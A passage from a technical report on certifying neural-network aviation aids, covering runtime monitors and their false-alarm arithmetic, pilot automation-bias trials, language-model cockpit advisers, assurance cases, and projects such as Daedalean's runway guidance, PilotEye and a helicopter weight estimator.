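Satellite navigation is the obvious source for checking the camera's position estimate, but the comparison catches gross errors much better than moderate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that satellite navigation has a typical error of 4 metres and the camera 6 metres. If both errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the two positions typically differ by √(4² + 6²) = 7.2 metres. Allowing one false alarm in 100,000 comparisons puts the alarm threshold at about 32 metres. If the camera then developed an error of 20 metres on top of its usual error, enough to put a small runway beside its true position, the alarm would trigger in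 only about 5 per cent of comparisons.

A disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. That is a serious problem if the aircraft must keep steering, though it hardly matters if the response is to blank a display. A camera system sold as a backup for satellite navigation has a harder problem, because it can't be checked against satellite navigation when that fails, which is when the backup is needed. Its designers would need another reference, or evidence that the system is safe enough without one.

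### Why most alerts are false

A monitor with impressive test results can produce mostly false alerts when the failures it looks for are rare. Suppose one approach in 10,000 has an unsafe output, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. In a million approaches:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Output unsafe (100 approaches) | 95 | 5 |
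| Output safe (999,900 approaches) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. In general, if p is the share of approaches with an unsafe output, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

A pilot who flies 200 approaches a year would see about two false alerts a year and one true alert about every 50 years. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alert rate would have to fall from about one in 100 approaches to about one in 10,500.

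Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of an alert. Assuming one approach per flight hour, the runway aid's safety targets allow 10 misleading displays and 1,000 blank ones in a million approaches. The monitor's 5 misses are within the limit for misleading displays, but its roughly 10,100 blanks are about ten times the limit for blank ones.

The false-alarm rate also has to be given per approach. The aid updates its display 77 times on each approach, so if each update had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 54 per cent of approaches would have at least one. Pilots may therefore not tolerate a monitor with a reported false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per image.

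Combining monitors can help, depending on the rule used to combine them. In the LARD study, an image was rejected if any monitor raised an alarm, which increased both detections and false alarms. Suppose the aid instead had two monitors with the rates above and went blank only if both raised an alarm. If they were independent, they would catch about 90 of the 100 unsafe approaches and raise only 100 false alarms in a million. Both results would be within the aid's limits, although the 10 misses would leave almost no margin. But if the two monitors shared their false alarms, the second would provide no benefit.

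### Handing over to a trusted function

Runtime assurance combines a monitor with a backup that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes such an arrangement for unmanned aircraft. In the 2017 edition, as Cima and colleagues explain, a safety monitor watches a complex function that controls the aircraft. When the monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching an unsafe state, a switch gives control to a simpler recovery function. Engineers develop the monitor, switch and recovery function to a trusted standard, and may then be able to use a complex function that doesn't meet that standard. An appendix treats a human pilot as the complex function, with a recovery system that prevents flight into terrain.

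The idea is older than its use with neural networks. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture, which has the same basic parts, to test new controllers safely on critical systems.

The boundary at which the switch operates has to leave enough room for the recovery. Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a runway, as in the system that Paul and colleagues assume. The aircraft can move e metres sideways from the centreline before a wheel leaves the runway. Its measured position may be wrong by s metres. It is drifting outwards at v metres a second, detection and switching take t seconds, and the recovery function can slow the drift by a metres per second squared. The boundary must then be no further from the centreline than

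e − s − vt − v²/2a

With the illustrative values e = 12, s = 3, v = 2, t = 1 and a = 1, this is 5 metres. It falls to 3 metres if switching takes 2 seconds, and to 1.5 metres if switching takes 1 second but the aircraft drifts at 3 metres a second. At 1.5 metres, ordinary steering corrections might trigger needless takeovers. The position error s must be a bound that is almost never exceeded, such as the protection levels used in satellite navigation, because the actual error would exceed a typical value about a third of the time.

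Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system from 2020 in which a monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far outside its safety margins, if a conventional vision program's estimate of the centreline differs significantly from the neural network's, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unusual. The designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to use it to enforce safety.

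A taxiing aircraft can recover simply by stopping, though Cima and colleagues point out that it may be in danger if it stops on a runway. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its recovery function has to keep it flying and may need to find the runway or avoid traffic, which is the task that required a network. Cima and colleagues also warn that switching to a recovery function can introduce behaviour that is hard to analyse. A function that works well from level flight might work badly if it takes over during a steep turn.

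#### When the product only gives advice

Because the runway aid does not control the aircraft, its fallback is to remove its advice, and the pilot then continues by looking outside or goes around. This fallback still takes time. At 35 metres a second, an aircraft 300 metres from the runway reaches it in less than 9 seconds. If the monitor needs 1 second to confirm a fault and the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, less than 5 seconds remain to decide whether to go around.

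The pilot must also be able to tell when the aid has stopped giving advice. If the aid kept showing its last position instead of going blank, the pilot could follow information that was several seconds old. A traffic display needs a separate failure warning, because an empty screen normally means that no aircraft are near.

Cima and colleagues assessed the hazards of an advisory traffic detector. They rate losing the function as a minor failure condition if the system warns the crew, major if it does not, and hazardous if it does not and another aircraft is on a collision course. They rate wrong guidance the same way. A monitor that detects the failure can therefore reduce its rating from major or hazardous to minor. The ratings assume that the crew keep looking for traffic as carefully as they would without the system.

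### Can a monitor justify weaker assurance of the model?

If a trusted monitor stops every dangerous output, it seems unnecessary to assure the network to the same standard. The argument is attractive because engineers know how to assure a small rule-based monitor and don't know how to assure a large network. Its arithmetic is

P(misleading output) = P(network wrong) × P(monitor misses | network wrong)

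Suppose the runway aid's network would mislead the pilot on one approach in 1,000 without a monitor, and the monitor misses one such failure in 100. The aid then misleads the pilot on 10⁻⁵ of approaches, which meets the target. But the monitor's miss rate has to be measured on the network's failures. If a tenth of those failures come from glare that also disables the monitor, the aid misleads the pilot on about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches, eleven times the target.

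Shared hardware is the easiest dependence to recognise. Glare, dirt or a knocked mounting can affect every monitor that uses the same camera, including a conventional vision program with no learned parts. A second camera helps against dirt but not against fog, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or different types of sensor over duplicates.

A network and its monitor may also depend on the same training data, which is harder to notice. If the training images omit wet runways, neither the network nor a monitor fitted to the same images learns anything about them. An appearance monitor might reject a wet runway as unusual, but only if the wetness changes something it measures. If the labels are wrong, the network and the monitor may both learn the mistake. Cima and colleagues expect different networks to behave differently on unfamiliar images, so disagreement among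 several can serve as a warning, although networks trained on the same data can still agree on a wrong answer.

A monitor that reads the network's internal signals is the least independent type. In the LARD test with heavy noise, such a monitor caught 6 per cent of the errors and rejected 46 per cent of the correct images, probably because the noise had distorted the signals it used.

Testing a network and its monitor together takes as long as testing a single component to the same target. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses at most one failure in 100, the developer has to test it on about 300 independent network failures, and it has to catch them all. If the network fails on one approach in 1,000, collecting those failures takes about 300,000 approaches, as many as a direct test of the 10⁻⁵ target requires. Developers can create failures artificially to save time,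 but then have to show that these resemble the failures that occur in service.

The monitor also needs its own assurance. If it fails to catch a misleading position, the result is a major failure condition, so the aid's monitor would need DAL C. A rule about sun angle could realistically meet that level, but an autoencoder would raise the same questions about data, training and generalisation as the network it checks. Cima and colleagues argue that once a monitor is complex enough to recognise the faults, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the main function.

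They therefore reject monitoring as a general substitute for assuring the network. Their proposal requires a high assurance level for the network, the software that filters its outputs over time and the out-of-distribution monitor together, and an F3269 arrangement cannot reduce that level. They leave open whether future work could justify some credit for runtime assurance. EASA did not recognise the 2017 edition of F3269 as an acceptable means of compliance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* recommends more research on real-time monitoring.

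Their position seems too strict for some systems. If satellite navigation measures an aircraft's distance from the runway edge, and braking is a safe response, the monitor can work without processing images or identifying why the network failed. Weaker assurance of the network might then be reasonable. It is much harder to justify when the monitor looks for faults in the same images the network uses.

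The network would need to be accurate even if the monitor were perfect. If the runway aid's network were wrong on 1 per cent of approaches and the monitor caught every error, the pilot would never see a misleading position, but the display would go blank ten times as often as its safety target allows.

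## Testing the pilot and the system together

The safety assessment of an advisory aid relies on the pilot to catch the aid's mistakes. The assessment of the invented runway aid rates a wrong position on the display as major because it assumes that the pilot will compare the display with the view outside and reject it. Suppose that following the wrong position all the way down would be hazardous. On the large-aeroplane scale, that may happen at most 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour, while the aid may show a misleading position up to 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. If the aid misleads at that maximum rate, pilots must follow no more than one misleading display in a hundred. Tests of the network do not measure how often pilots follow a misleading display, so the applicant has to test pilots.

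### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information and thinking about it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a pilot overlooks a vehicle on the runway because the display looks normal. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite signs that it is wrong, as when a pilot steers towards a taxiway that the runway aid has marked as the runway.

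A pilot who rejected all advice would never follow wrong advice, but would get no benefit from the aid. Researchers therefore aim for appropriate reliance, which *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Measuring it requires two rates: the share of correct advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. A questionnaire about trust cannot replace either rate, because trust is an attitude and these rates measure behaviour.

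### The classic experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button at points on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

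| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 handled correctly | 71.9 handled correctly |
| 6 that the aid missed | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.92 instructions followed | No instruction |

(Averages per student.)

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for those without it. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid was wrong on about one event in five. But this total counts every mistake equally, and a wrong instruction in a cockpit can do far more harm than a late response to a gauge.

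The students also underestimated the aid, thinking it detected about 81 per cent of events when it detected 94 per cent. They still relied on it too much, so underestimating an aid does little to prevent overreliance.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they must verify every instruction, and some also learned about automation bias. On average they missed 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events, regardless of condition. Adding a second crew member therefore didn't reduce the number of missed events, at least among students.

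In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who were used to electronic cockpit displays. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But this was an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" cues that had not been there, so interviews after a flight are a poor record of what a pilot checked.

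An applicant cannot apply the error rates to another product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so the applicant has to run trials with the actual display.

### Whether confidence and explanations help

A display could show how confident the system is or why it gives its advice. Experiments disagree about the value of both.

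In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an automated recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, the recommender also showed how it had reached its advice and what each plan would probably lead to. In those missions, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. About half the students also saw whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which had no net effect. When confidence was low, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice.

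Pilots have reacted similarly when an aid reported low confidence. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise, pilots used an aid to deal with ice forming on the aircraft. Those who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. This partly supports the runway aid's design, which blanks the display when the score is low.

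In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from earlier research. They consider displaying confidence scores more promising than giving explanations, provided the scores are well calibrated, and warn that explanations can lead even experts to trust a system blindly. The disagreement may come partly from different meanings of "explanation". Tatasciore's students saw facts about the mission that they could check, whereas many of the explanations that Zhang's team discusses describe how the model works.

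Overall accuracy can also hide how often people catch wrong advice, which is the result that matters for safety. If 75 per cent of advice is correct and an explanation leads people to accept 8 percentage points more of that correct advice, their overall accuracy rises by 6 points even if they catch no more of the wrong advice. In two earlier studies by Tatasciore's group, most of the benefit came from accepting correct advice. Other researchers found that explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

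Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 32 professional pilots choosing an airport to divert to. One version of their aid recommended up to three airports once an emergency had begun. Another gave hints throughout the flight by marking possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, but made no recommendations. A third combined the two, and a fourth had no AI. The continuous hints led pilots to think more about matters beyond the system's limits, and pilots decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations. The researchers argue that a recommendation makes people reason backwards from an answer, while hints let them work forwards from the situation. For the runway aid, a comparable change would be to draw the detected runway outline over the camera image, so that the pilot can see anything the network has mistaken for a runway.

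### A trial for the runway aid

Trials with professional pilots are usually small. In an Inside Science article, a researcher called 16 pilots a reasonable number for one study because high-fidelity simulators are expensive. In autumn 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested a cockpit assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing with 21 commercial pilots. Each pilot flew three situations with the assistant and three without, while researchers recorded eye movements, decisions, workload and situational awareness. This design is good for comparing workload, but showing that pilots rarely follow wrong advice would require more participants.

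A trial of the invented aid could go as follows. All the numbers are illustrative.

1. The applicant recruits 90 pilots who resemble the aid's future users, including some who fly only a few hours a year. Sixty fly with the aid and 30 without it.
2. The pilots with the aid get the same training as a customer would, including its warning that the display can be wrong. They do not know that the trial concerns wrong displays.
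3. Each pilot flies 24 simulated approaches. The aid works correctly on all but one, which the researchers choose at random from the last ten.
4. On that approach the sun is low, and a controller makes a radio call that needs an answer. At 1 kilometre from the runway, the display starts to guide the pilot towards a parallel taxiway. At 35 metres a second, the aircraft is 300 metres out 20 seconds later.
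5. The pilots without the aid fly the same approach, which shows how many would have lined up with the taxiway anyway.

The researchers should fix the measures, and the definition of rejecting the display in time, before the first flight:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of pilots who stop following the display or go around before 300 metres |
| Time to reject | From the first wrong display to the first control input away from it |
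| Needless rejections | Share of correct displays that pilots reject |
| Checks outside | Eye tracking, because pilots may misremember what they looked at |
| Largest sideways error | Simulator log |

A pilot who never rejects the display has no rejection time to include in the average. Leaving such pilots out would make the results look better than they were, so the researchers should report how many pilots had rejected the display within 5, 10 and 20 seconds.

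The trial must not ask pilots to judge their position before the display appears. Participants in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* were very sceptical of AI advice that contradicted a judgement they had already formed. Asking first might be a useful safeguard in service, but in a trial it would make the pilots look more careful than they normally are.

If all 60 pilots reject the wrong display, the share of pilots who would follow it is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 16 pilots the limit would be 17 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent would take about 300 pilots. If only 57 of the 60 reject the display, the limit rises to 12 per cent.

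Even the perfect result does not support the assumption at the start of this section. If misleading displays occur 10⁻⁵ times per hour and pilots follow up to 5 per cent of them, the hazardous outcome could occur 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, five times the limit. The applicant could test more pilots or make misleading displays rarer. Otherwise, it would have to rate a misleading display as hazardous, which would require DAL B and put the aid above EASA's current limit.

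### Why frequent errors make pilots more watchful

Showing each of the 60 pilots five wrong displays would be a much cheaper way to get 300 observations, but the first wrong display changes how the pilot treats the rest. Suppose 12 of the 60 pilots follow the first one, and pilots then follow only 2 per cent of the remaining 240, or about 5. The pooled result is 17 out of 300, or about 6 per cent. In service, nearly every wrong display would be the pilot's first, so the relevant figure is 12 out of 60, or 20 per cent.

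Tatasciore and colleagues describe a theory that accounts for this, in which people look at information according to how useful they expect it to be. If q is the chance that the display is wrong, L the harm from following it and c the effort of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

q × L > c

A pilot who has seen one wrong display in ten approaches has 10,000 times as much reason to check as one who believes the rate is 10⁻⁵ per approach. At that lower rate, a pilot who flies 200 approaches a year would see a misleading display about once in 500 years. No trial can reproduce such a low rate. Experimenters can only make sure the first wrong display is a surprise and analyse any later ones separately. The later ones are still useful for comparing two display designs.

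Participants in the classic experiments may also have been more watchful than people who rarely see an error. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 per cent of events, and the students using it had been warned that it could be wrong. Tatasciore's recommender was wrong on 25 per cent. The runway trial is probably optimistic too, because 23 correct approaches in one afternoon cannot create the habits that form over several years, and pilots in a simulator know they are being observed. Lending pilots the aid for some months before the trial would help those habits form.

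### Advisers built on language models

Some cockpit advisers under development produce text instead of a position. One product, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, is designed to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It is named after a decision-making method that many airlines teach, whose steps are facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. Ryan reports that the product was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA AI Days in September 2026. EASA considered only the first 50 entries, and conference attendees voted for the winners, so reaching the final is not evidence of safety. The company's brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, claims validation in an A350 simulator but gives no results. It also does not mention a language model, so the product may not use one.

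Other projects do use language models. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a research adviser that uses live flight-simulator data and aircraft manuals. *Enhancing flight deck decision support with distributed GenAI* (Pacheco De Almeida Prado, Zammit Mangion and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work among several AI agents. Airbus signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May 2026, with documentation and pilot assistance as the first intended uses (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*).

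Tests on aviation tasks do not necessarily measure safety. De Morais, Giollo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, gave pilots, novices and a language model the same six scenarios, some abstract gambles and some flight emergencies, and compared their risk preferences. Such a comparison can show whether a model's choices match those of pilots, but not how often the model gets facts wrong or whether a pilot would notice.

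Several of the assurance steps for the runway aid have no clear counterpart for open-ended text:

| Step | Runway aid | Language-model adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operating conditions | Ranges of distance, sun angle and so on | Any question, in any wording, about any situation |
| Control the training data | Images that the developer collected and labelled | Usually a vast body of text that another company collected for general use |
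| Define an error | Distance from the true corner positions | Several answers may be acceptable, and one answer may be partly wrong |
| Keep the test independent | Runways absent from the training data | Hard to show that the model has not already seen the test material |
| Calibrate confidence | Compare scores with how often the network is right | The model's probability for each word is not the probability that the advice is right |
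| Monitor the output | Check against physics or another sensor | Software can check a runway length against a database, but not a whole argument |

Issue 02 of EASA's guidance leaves language models to later issues. Developers can recover some of the missing steps by narrowing the task. If ordinary software calculates fuel and runway lengths, and the model can only choose from a fixed list of airports, engineers can define what counts as a wrong answer and count errors. But the adviser then loses much of the flexibility that was the reason for using a language model.

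A trial with pilots also changes when the system produces text. The seeded error might be one wrong runway length in an otherwise correct summary, which is harder to spot than a display pointing at a taxiway. Reading 100 words at 240 words a minute takes 25 seconds, during which the light aircraft in the example travels 875 metres. Text is therefore better suited to planning a diversion in cruise than to the final approach. The researchers would also have to script the answers so that every pilot sees the same error, and use a separate study of the model's mistakes to justify the errors they chose.

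### What EASA expects and what pilots' associations doubt

EASA's guidance has a chapter on human factors with five topics. For the runway aid, they might lead to requirements like these:

- operational explainability: the pilot can tell what the aid has detected and when not to use it
- human-AI teaming: the division of tasks is clear, which matters mostly if a later version can steer
- interaction and interface: the pilot can read the display at a glance in low sun
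- error management: the design makes a pilot's mistakes less likely and easier to correct
- failure management: the pilot notices a blank display and knows what to do next

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes explainability and human-centred design as key to its proposed rules, because operators must understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene safely. EASA also took part in a four-year German project on AI for pilots and controllers. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), the project found that trust depends on clear information about what a system can and cannot do, suitable training and the gradual introduction of new functions. But how much people trust a system may not match how much they rely on it. The students in Skitka's experiment relied too heavily on an aid even though they underrated it.

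In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) are wary of treating a human "in the loop" as a sufficient safeguard. They warn that over-reliance can lead pilots to neglect their own senses, and that a system may offer made-up solutions without alerting the user. They want AI to present options, never a fixed outcome, and to show the reasons for each option and the system's confidence in it. This would suit a diversion adviser, although the experiments above give only mixed support for showing confidence. It does not fit the runway aid, which has one position to show.

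ECA and IFALPA also argue that people who remain accountable for a decision need enough control and understanding to justify it. They worry that unclear liability could lead pilots to protect themselves from blame instead of making the best decision. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly improve their performance. An applicant who wants credit for the pilot's checks therefore needs trial results, even if the flight manual makes the pilot responsible for checking.

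## How trial projects have assembled their evidence

A dataset review, an error rate, a flight test and a pilot trial each provide different evidence, and an authority has to judge whether together they support a single claim about safety. An assurance case sets out the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. It gives an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and records the remaining doubts.

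### An assurance case for the runway aid

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical runway aid claims that, within its ODD, the aid shows a misleading position on at most one approach in 100,000. The developer argues that the network alone would show a misleading position on at most one approach in 1,000, and that the monitor misses at most one in 100 of these errors (1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁵). The table breaks down this argument with illustrative numbers.

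| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The ODD covers the conditions that affect the network | Data flights and searches for failures | Nobody listed reflections on wet tarmac |
| 2. Without the monitor, the aid would mislead on at most 1 approach in 1,000 | 3,000 approaches to unfamiliar runways, none misleading | Only 60 of them had low sun |
| 3. The monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of the network's failures | 300 failures, all caught | Engineers created the failures artificially |
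| 4. The network on the aircraft behaves like the one tested | Identical outputs on 10,000 images | The compiler has changed since |
| 5. A misleading display is no worse than major | All 60 pilots in a trial rejected one | Up to 5 per cent of pilots might still follow one |

A reviewer can check each row by asking how the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. In row 2, the 3,000 approaches might have used only 20 runways. If one runway in 100 has a feature that misleads the network, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 20 has it. Even with no misleading display in the 60 low-sun approaches, the rate in low sun could still be as high as 5 per cent. If low sun affects 2 per cent of approaches, that rate alone would use up the allowance of 1 in 1,000.

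The reviewer also has to check that the rows fit together. Multiplying rows 2 and 3 is valid only if the monitor catches real failures as reliably as artificial ones. Rows 2 and 3 each hold with 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence that both hold may be only 90 per cent. If the developer retrained the network after the 3,000 approaches, row 2 describes a different network from the one in the product. Row 5 fails if following a wrong display would be hazardous, because the safety assessment then allows only one pilot in a hundred to follow it.

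For each doubt, the applicant can collect more evidence, restrict the aid's use or ask the authority to accept the risk openly. Excluding low sun from the ODD would deal with the doubt in row 2, provided an onboard system can detect it.

Christensen and colleagues describe an assurance case that other researchers wrote for a Safety Net. The case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram claims and evidence. Its main argument is short because engineers can check the system against every entry in the decision table. A camera system's case depends on many more claims, and each project below provides evidence for only some of them.

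### The FAA and Daedalean runway study

The system that the FAA and Daedalean studied is the closest real counterpart to the invented aid. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how it guides a light aircraft from 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) to 0.3 nautical miles from the runway. The system is meant for hard runways in daylight, with visibility above 4 kilometres and the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon.

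One network finds the runway in the camera image, and the software crops the image to the area around it. Four more networks, identical except for their random starting weights, then measure six features of the runway's shape. Ordinary software averages their measurements, converts the averages into a position using the runway's width from a database, and smooths the result over time. When the four networks' measurements disagree, the system increases its stated uncertainty.

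The study analysed two uses: advising a pilot and landing an aircraft with no pilot. The project focused on assisting pilots of light aircraft, as a low-risk first use, through equipment that the regulations do not require.

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carried a prototype on two flights in Florida with FAA staff on board. The flights included 18 approaches according to the summary, although the appendix plots 20. Some approaches were to runways in the training data, and others were to runways the networks had not been trained on.

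| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Familiar runway, first ordinary approach | Guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS path for most of the approach |
| Familiar runway, deliberate sharp turns | The system lost the runway for a few seconds, then found it again |
| New runway with a parallel one beside it | Good guidance on two approaches, none on the other two |
| New runway, severe sun glare | Good guidance, with distance and height slightly too low on the first approach |
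| Runway with little training data, around sunset | Guidance began later as the light faded, but always more than 1 nautical mile out |
| Final landing in low light, outside the operating limits | No guidance |

The FAA pilots also said that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway that they could see.

Most of these failures left the pilot without guidance, which is less dangerous than wrong guidance. When the parallel runway came into view first, the system's estimated uncertainty was very high, so it showed nothing. Between airports, though, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The distance and height estimates were too low because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong. If the database listed a 32-metre runway as 30 metres wide, an aircraft 2 kilometres away would seem 125 metres too close. The height estimate would be too low by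 the same proportion, so the approach angle would still look right. The database is therefore part of the assurance case, because even a perfect network would give the same wrong distance.

The flights could not show accuracy much finer than 10 metres, because GPS was the only reference and had an assumed error of 10 metres.

Results on stored images show more clearly how well the networks performed on new runways. On real training images, each of the six shape measurements fell within the stated margin 73 to 88 per cent of the time. On runways excluded from training, the range was 22 to 78 per cent. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised some aspects of the runways it trained on. They used the validation set as the test set, which they say a real certification project would not do.

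They also tested which parts of the image the networks relied on, by sliding a small blurred square across it and recording how much the calculated position changed. It changed most when the square covered the runway's corners and edges or the horizon. This is evidence that the networks were not relying on, say, a nearby hangar, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

The system that flew also differed from the one in the safety analysis. Its out-of-distribution detector was switched off because it was unfinished, and its computer could search the full image for a runway only every 1.4 seconds, which explains the losses during sharp turns. In an assurance case, a reviewer would have to establish which results still apply to the final version. Even 18 approaches with no misleading guidance would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that it occurs on fewer than about 15 per cent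 of approaches.

### PilotEye and its audits

PilotEye, the camera-based traffic detector from Daedalean and Avidyne, has come further towards approval. According to the companies' account in Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft type, and EASA was to validate the work at the same time. The target is design assurance level C (DAL C).

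The FAA usually audits airborne software in four stages, covering plans, development, verification and the final package. PilotEye had completed two audits by June 2025, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). The American pilots' association, AOPA, reports in *Daedalean PilotEye* that the third began that summer. If the audits followed the usual order, the auditors had by then reviewed the plans and development records but not the test results, which are the hardest part for a learned component.

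Public accounts describe the method but give few results. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, said the company was collecting flight data over terrain from deserts to mountains. It trains the network on one dataset, verifies it on another and then locks it. AOPA reports that the detector tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens, but performs worse as visibility falls. Neither account gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of aircraft encountered in tests. The authorities may well have these figures, but without them outsiders cannot use PilotEye to judge how much evidence is enough at DAL C.

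Gouverneur expected approval by the end of 2025. That August, the drone maker Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean for about $225 million and planned to prioritise uncrewed aircraft, according to AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025). ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2025) reported on 22 December that the purchase was complete. Gouverneur moved to running military programmes, though Aerospace Testing International reported in January 2026 that civil development would continue.

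It is unclear whether either authority has since approved PilotEye. In September 2026, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) included it among the AI technologies moving into light aircraft, but the article's summary mentions no approval. The first approval of a learned component at this level would probably have been widely reported, so the work is most likely unfinished.

### The runway-sign classifier

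Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have also shown that a network for classifying runway signs can be compatible with conventional assurance up to DAL C. The network in the emergency-braking example also reads signs, but the runway-sign project tested the process, to see whether a developer can produce what the existing standards require.

That result is less surprising than it sounds, because a network can meet the DAL C coverage requirement on a single image, so meeting it reveals little about the network. Compliance is still useful because the plans, reviews and records guard against ordinary mistakes in the surrounding software. But a demonstration of compatibility is not an approval, and compliance does not show how often the classifier would misread a sign in rain or at an unfamiliar airport. Measuring that takes a statistical test on independent images.

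### The helicopter weight estimator

Helicopters have no sensor for their weight. Operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, and use a deliberately pessimistic total. A more accurate figure would improve terrain warnings and help predict when mechanical parts need replacing. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the weight at take-off. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, assumes DAL C.

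The network receives 14 quantities, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. It is a recurrent network, which processes the moments in order and carries some values forward from one to the next. The software resets those values before each estimate, so an earlier take-off cannot influence the estimate for a later one.

The requirement was an average error below 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight. On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9 per cent. To allow for chance, the team drew 10,000 random resamples from the test errors, a method called bootstrapping. It concluded with 99 per cent confidence that the average error over all take-offs in the operating conditions is below 2 per cent. This conclusion assumes that the test samples represent those take-offs.

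A model with a small average error can still make a few very large errors. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, tested another version of the estimator on 4,288 samples. Its average error was 0.053 on the model's own scale, but its largest was 0.55, about ten times as much. The requirement allowed errors of up to 1.0. The average may be what matters for tracking the wear of parts over hundreds of flights, but the reliability of an alert during a single take-off depends on how often the large errors occur.

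### Moving a trained model to aircraft hardware

The accuracy tests above are useful only if the network behaves the same way on the aircraft. Developers train a network on powerful computers with software that is unsuitable for a cockpit, so engineers have to rebuild it for an avionics processor. The two weight-estimator papers show how to check that the rebuild changes nothing important.

The rebuild starts from a written description of the trained model. A formula alone leaves too much open, so Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail:

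1. the mathematical formula
2. the number format, and what happens when a value is too large for it
3. the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as eˣ
4. how the processor carries out and rounds each step

The order of additions matters because computers round. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A network performs thousands or millions of such additions, so two programs that implement the same formula correctly can produce slightly different outputs.

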